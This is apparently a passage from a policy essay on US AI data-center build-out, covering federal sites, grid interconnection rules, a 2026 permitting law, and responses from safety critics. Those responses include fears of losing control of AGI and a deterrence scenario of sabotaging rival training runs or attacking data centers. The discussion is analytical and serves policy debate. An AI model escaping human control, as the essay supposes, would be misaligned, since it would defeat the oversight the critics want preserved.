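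The terms for Paducah also differ considerably from Biden's. Its gas plants would have needed carbon capture to meet his clean-power requirement, and the department's announcement doesn't mention evaluating models or protecting their weights. The plan includes more generation than the campus needs so that it can supply the surrounding grid. This fits the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. Biden had a similar aim when he required developers to pay for their own infrastructure.

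The project is still a plan. Kentucky regulators must approve the agreement to supply its power. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, about four years after Biden's target for federal sites, though some buildings could open earlier.

Other sites have had mixed results. The department announced a similar partnership at Portsmouth, Ohio. At Savannah River in South Carolina, it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 GW of on-site power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it promoted two sites in October 2025 and invited proposals, but by August 2026 it was not accepting them and had shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

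Officials are using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centers, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). This approach seems to have limits, since at Paducah the state still has a say over the power supply.

### New rules for connecting to the grid

In October 2025 Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, to consider national rules for connecting large electricity users. On June 18, 2026, the commission instead ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. It wanted faster studies, protection for other customers and clearer rules for data centers with their own generation. It also asked for new services for users that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. Those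 services could matter a great deal, because Norris and colleagues found that the existing grid has room for many new data centers if they cut back at peak times.

The June orders did not themselves change any grid operator's rules (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also did less than the administration had wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

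PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia, had its own plan to cut power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. In October the commission rejected most of it, saying it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). The following month, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a one-year review. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) describes this and the other operators' filings, which were still proposals. A one-year study would help in a region with such long waits for power, but developers would still need any new lines the study called for.

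Even final rules would not cover many of the largest sites. Texas, which has three of the seven Stargate sites, runs a separate grid mostly outside the commission's authority.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress has since gone further than either president could by order. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in November 2026, the House approved it by 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. MPR News reports that the act sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court. It also exempts projects with limited federal involvement from NEPA review. This exemption resembles the presumption in Trump's order but now has the force of law. A later president could revoke Trump's order as easily as he revoked Biden's, but would need Congress to repeal the act.

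The law is also meant to make data centers pay for the energy they use, so part of Biden's condition on costs has returned in a different form. This does not mean that his other conditions will also return.

Supporters included industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Many Democrats objected to the limits on court challenges and weaker environmental protections. Clean-energy advocates were more hopeful. They considered the changes crucial to replacing fossil fuels, according to *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026).

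Trump predicted that the permitting law would produce the largest boom in infrastructure investment since the interstate highways. The law is too new to have sped up any project, and its effect on AI will depend partly on which projects his administration approves. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democrats who negotiated the law, wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support. If agencies use the law mainly for gas projects, many of those projects will still have to wait for turbines.

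## How safety and governance critics answered

Some critics of the build-out feared that companies would lose control of AI more capable than people, or that governments would fight over it. Others objected to higher electricity bills, pollution and the power of large technology companies. A company that ran its data center on clean power and paid all of the center's costs would satisfy much of the second group, even if it trained a model there that nobody could control.

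### Does a race leave time for safety?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, attacked the idea of an AI race in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He criticized what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its rivals and use the resulting military advantage to make other countries accept its terms.

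Tegmark called the race between the US and China to build AGI a "suicide race", meaning that both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so the country that gets there first would be the first to lose control. He also expects an American push to provoke a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners.

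He proposed going "full steam ahead" with AI that people can control, for uses such as medicine and driving. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines must. This is an argument against what Aschenbrenner wanted the largest data centers for, not against data centers as such, because the same chips can run a medical model or train an AGI.

A bid for dominance might also provoke an attack, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would stand by while another tried to monopolize superintelligence. A rival would be in danger whether the project succeeded or its developers lost control, so it would try to sabotage the project. They call this standoff Mutual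 Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying, then secretly degrade a training run, openly hack a data center's cooling or power plant, and finally bomb the data center.

Gigawatt data centers make good targets because they are visible to satellites, and building one underground would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. Splitting a training run among many sites might not help much, because an attack on one could delay the others.

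But Hendrycks and his co-authors don't want America to stop building. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the most dangerous abilities and neither side could check that the other had stopped. They favor more domestic chip factories, remote sites for data centers, and inspections to show rivals which sites only serve customers. Their theory works only if a rival recognizes a bid for superintelligence in time and believes that sabotage won't start a war. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear Fallacy* questions whether deterrence can stabilize such a race, and argues that building more chips and bigger models only speeds up the race.

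Aschenbrenner agreed with the critics about much of the danger but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the country in front might have to stop for six months at a critical moment to make its AI safe. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop. He thought a treaty unlikely to hold, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.

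This is a good argument for having a lead, but it doesn't show that anyone would use it to work on safety. American companies are also racing each other. One that paused for six months could fall behind its domestic competitors even if the United States were two years ahead of China. The government would have to make them all pause, or the companies would have to agree to do so. China could also erase the lead by stealing a model's weights, as Aschenbrenner himself warned.

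### How much time slower growth would buy

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how it would change if growth in computing power slowed.

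In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation and on the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too. Because the time horizon and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies a fixed relationship:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete. The researchers estimated the ratio between the two growth rates from OpenAI's past, then applied it to the company's own spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests. The most capable systems,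 which Tegmark fears most, would be delayed longest because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so their differences come mostly from computation. The resulting estimate implies that ten times as much training computation makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, it rests on only two families, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If that leveling off is real, a slowdown would cause even longer delays.

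A more serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the model assumes computing power limits research and AI cannot speed up its own development by doing AI researchers' work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast delays are probably too long.

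If only American companies slowed down, some of the time gained would come at the expense of their lead over China. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) agree with Aschenbrenner that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners. But they want democracies to gain ground relative to their rivals, and say this does not require a faster build-out overall. The United States could lengthen its lead by keeping chips from China, without any additional construction.

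### What safety rules would cost

Some people accept that the United States is in an AI race with China but argue that it still has room for safety rules. Scott Alexander made this case in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He started from an estimate that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which he took to be a lead of one or two years.

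He then estimated the cost of complying with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the annual budgets of two nonprofits that do similar testing at $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected a model like GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A 2% increase in training costs would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

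His training cost looks too high. Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole Abilene site at about $31 billion. If its equipment lasts three years, a 100-day run on all of it would use up about $2.8 billion, and $25 million of testing would be nearly 1% of that. But Alexander also considered being wrong by a factor of ten, and even having ten rules that each cost that much. The conclusion holds up fairly well:

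| Scenario | US computing advantage over China |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 times |
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times |
| Ten rules each add 10% | 5 times |
| US sells China advanced chips | about 2 times |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses IFP's projection of the computing power each country would add in 2026. IFP expected the United States to add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued. The starting point is also uncertain. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors report that about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14% in China, a ratio of 5.4. A 2% cost would reduce that ratio to about 5.3.

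The assumption that delay adds only a small burden is harder to defend. A rule that held up each new model for three months would use up a quarter of a one-year lead, or an eighth of a two-year lead, even if the testing cost little. The bills whose costs Alexander estimated don't require such a wait, but a law that made companies get approval before release might. His estimate therefore works for the rules of 2025 but is of little use for judging stricter ones.

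Alexander thought China was competing mainly on uses of AI, such as robots and drones, and was willing to stay a year or two behind on models. If so, rules for hospitals and small businesses that use AI could matter more to the race than rules for a few large developers. Some safety rules might help the United States. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their model weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

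Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, thought companies used the race as an excuse. In *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025), a talk given before the plan came out, he accused their lobbyists of presenting any regulation as surrender to China. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked what winning would even mean. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, he also doubted that the country could find enough energy for AI, and thought this might be a very hard limit.

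### Federal help without safety conditions

IFP strongly supported faster construction but wanted conditions on government help. Its *Special Compute Zones* proposed areas where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, companies would have to defend their models against foreign intelligence services. IFP argued that no company would pay for that much security while its competitors didn't, and that fast access to energy was the best way to change this because it was the most valuable thing the government could offer.

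IFP criticized Biden's order for excluding ordinary gas plants, doing too little about permits and requiring too little security. Trump's order included gas plants and took steps to speed up permits, but dropped the security terms. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained that Biden's order would have burdened data centers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". It did not mention the testing and security terms, which would have cost developers much less than the clean power.

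The administration's supporters reasonably replied that data centers in the United States are easier to protect and oversee than those abroad, and some safety-minded groups agreed. IFP expected thieves to have less success at US sites, partly because American intelligence agencies have more resources and more freedom to respond. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* warned that a shortage of power could push developers overseas and expose their technology. It welcomed the plan's faster permits, its support for research on understanding and controlling models, and its testing of models for national-security risks. Anthropic needs a lot of power, so it also had a commercial reason to welcome the permits.

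*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, praised the plan's section on testing but said the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. In *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), Carson described the plan as more oversight without firm rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "missed opportunity". Anthropic wanted developers to be required to report publicly on their safety testing.

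Congress can regulate a data center on American soil, but only by passing a law. Attaching conditions to permits would have been quicker, and developers could have afforded them. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors modeled a 100 MW American data center and found that opening a year late would cost it about $550 million over its life. That is 22 times what Alexander allowed for a large company's safety testing. A government that could save developers a year would be in a strong position to ask for both testing and security.

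The administration later attached conditions. According to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*, by early 2026 the administration expected developers to help pay for transmission and new power generation, manage their water use and disclose more about their operations. These conditions address complaints about cost but not concerns about what the models can do.

Safety groups and the administration disagreed more sharply about selling chips to China. In 2025 the administration reversed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip there. Anthropic objected that the H20 has more memory bandwidth than any Chinese chip, which makes it valuable for running models even though its raw computing power is lower. Supporters say these sales discourage China from making its own chips. Alexander replied that China would buy American chips and still develop its own.

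The arguments about the Gulf are more evenly balanced. Carson noted that if the United Arab Emirates would otherwise have bought Chinese chips, the United States loses little by selling it American ones, but if it would have had none, the case for the deals is much weaker. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a large project takes 22 months there and 24 in the United States. They also found that a long war with Iran could drop the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries they compared. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site there, a risk that Aschenbrenner's warnings about theft and seizure did not cover.

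### Who pays for the power?

In July 2025, shortly before Trump released his plan, more than 90 groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan". They included unions, environmental and consumer groups, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. According to Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*, the groups wanted AI policy to provide good jobs, clean and affordable energy, and relief from technology monopolies. The launch statement left the detailed policies to the member groups, which included Memphis Community Against Pollution, from the city where xAI had installed its gas turbines.

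AI Now has since made more specific demands. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for requiring developers on federal land to use renewable power, go through state utility proceedings and study the effect on local utility bills. AI Now also wants to repeal federal tax breaks for AI companies. The Carnegie paper supports faster construction but also advises against subsidies, because public money is scarce and the industry is so profitable.

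Public Citizen's *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* predicted that households would pay higher bills to subsidize data centers, but gave no figures. It also said that Trump's order allowed new data centers without environmental review. That overstates the change, because the order narrowed reviews but did not abolish them.

PJM's capacity auction provides better evidence on bills. The auction pays every power plant the price of the last one needed, so extra demand from data centers raises what all customers pay. In *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction* (2025), PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction without data centers. It found that existing and expected data centers accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total. Spread over the region's roughly 67 million people, that is about $140 each,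 though businesses pay part of it.

Data centers don't always raise electricity prices. Wiser and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Utilities there could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. A new customer helps pay for the grid when it has capacity to spare, but raises prices for everyone when the grid is short of power plants, as PJM's is now.

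The industry replies that it can cover its own costs, and the available estimates support this. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity would cost a 100 MW data center $441 million over its life, less than opening a year late would. Electricity costs less than 5% of the data center's revenue. The model's revenue per gigawatt is about twice SemiAnalysis's estimate, but even at the lower figure, electricity would cost less than about 10% of revenue.

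Whether companies do pay depends on the rules. A developer that pays for its own power line can still drive up the price in PJM's auction. To avoid that, it would also have to add new generation, as the Paducah project plans to. On-site gas generation keeps some of the cost off other customers' bills but exposes neighbors to its exhaust.

Public opinion is a problem for the build-out whatever happens to bills. Carson said polls show that 70–90% of Americans are skeptical of AI and want it heavily regulated, but did not name the polls. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults, found less lopsided views, with half more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life and 10% more excited than concerned. Carson still has a good political point, which is that it is hard to ask people to accept power plants nearby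 for a technology whose makers say it may take their jobs.

Some towns have refused new data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, banned them for a year in August 2025. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Those figures use the full announced value of each project, and opposition may not have been the only cause. Some developers also probably built elsewhere. But a local ban can stop a project even if it has all its federal permits, and neither president's order could prevent that.

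### From conditions on building to limits on AI

The two groups of critics have different main complaints but share some concerns and goals. Public Citizen's reasons for regulation include avoiding catastrophic risks as well as protecting workers and the climate. Both groups want binding rules instead of voluntary promises, and both opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected one such attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025.

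In April 2025 Brakel wanted the Action Plan to include mandatory testing, a way to shut down any model, and a moratorium on AI that improves itself. Similar ideas reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the ban would reach systems already in use. The bill would remove the main reason for building the largest training clusters, though companies would still want data centers to run the models that remained legal.

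OpenAI, the company behind Stargate, has also shifted its position. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. This could help address the weakness in Aschenbrenner's argument, because companies that stopped together would not fall behind one another. The agreement would not bind Chinese companies unless they joined.

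Agreeing on a measure will be difficult. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would give the government a more direct role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models or limit how fast their abilities grow. These rules would apply to developers wherever they built, unlike Biden's terms. Most would not start until 18 months after the draft became law. By then, a developer that broke ground today could have nearly finished a gigawatt-scale data center.
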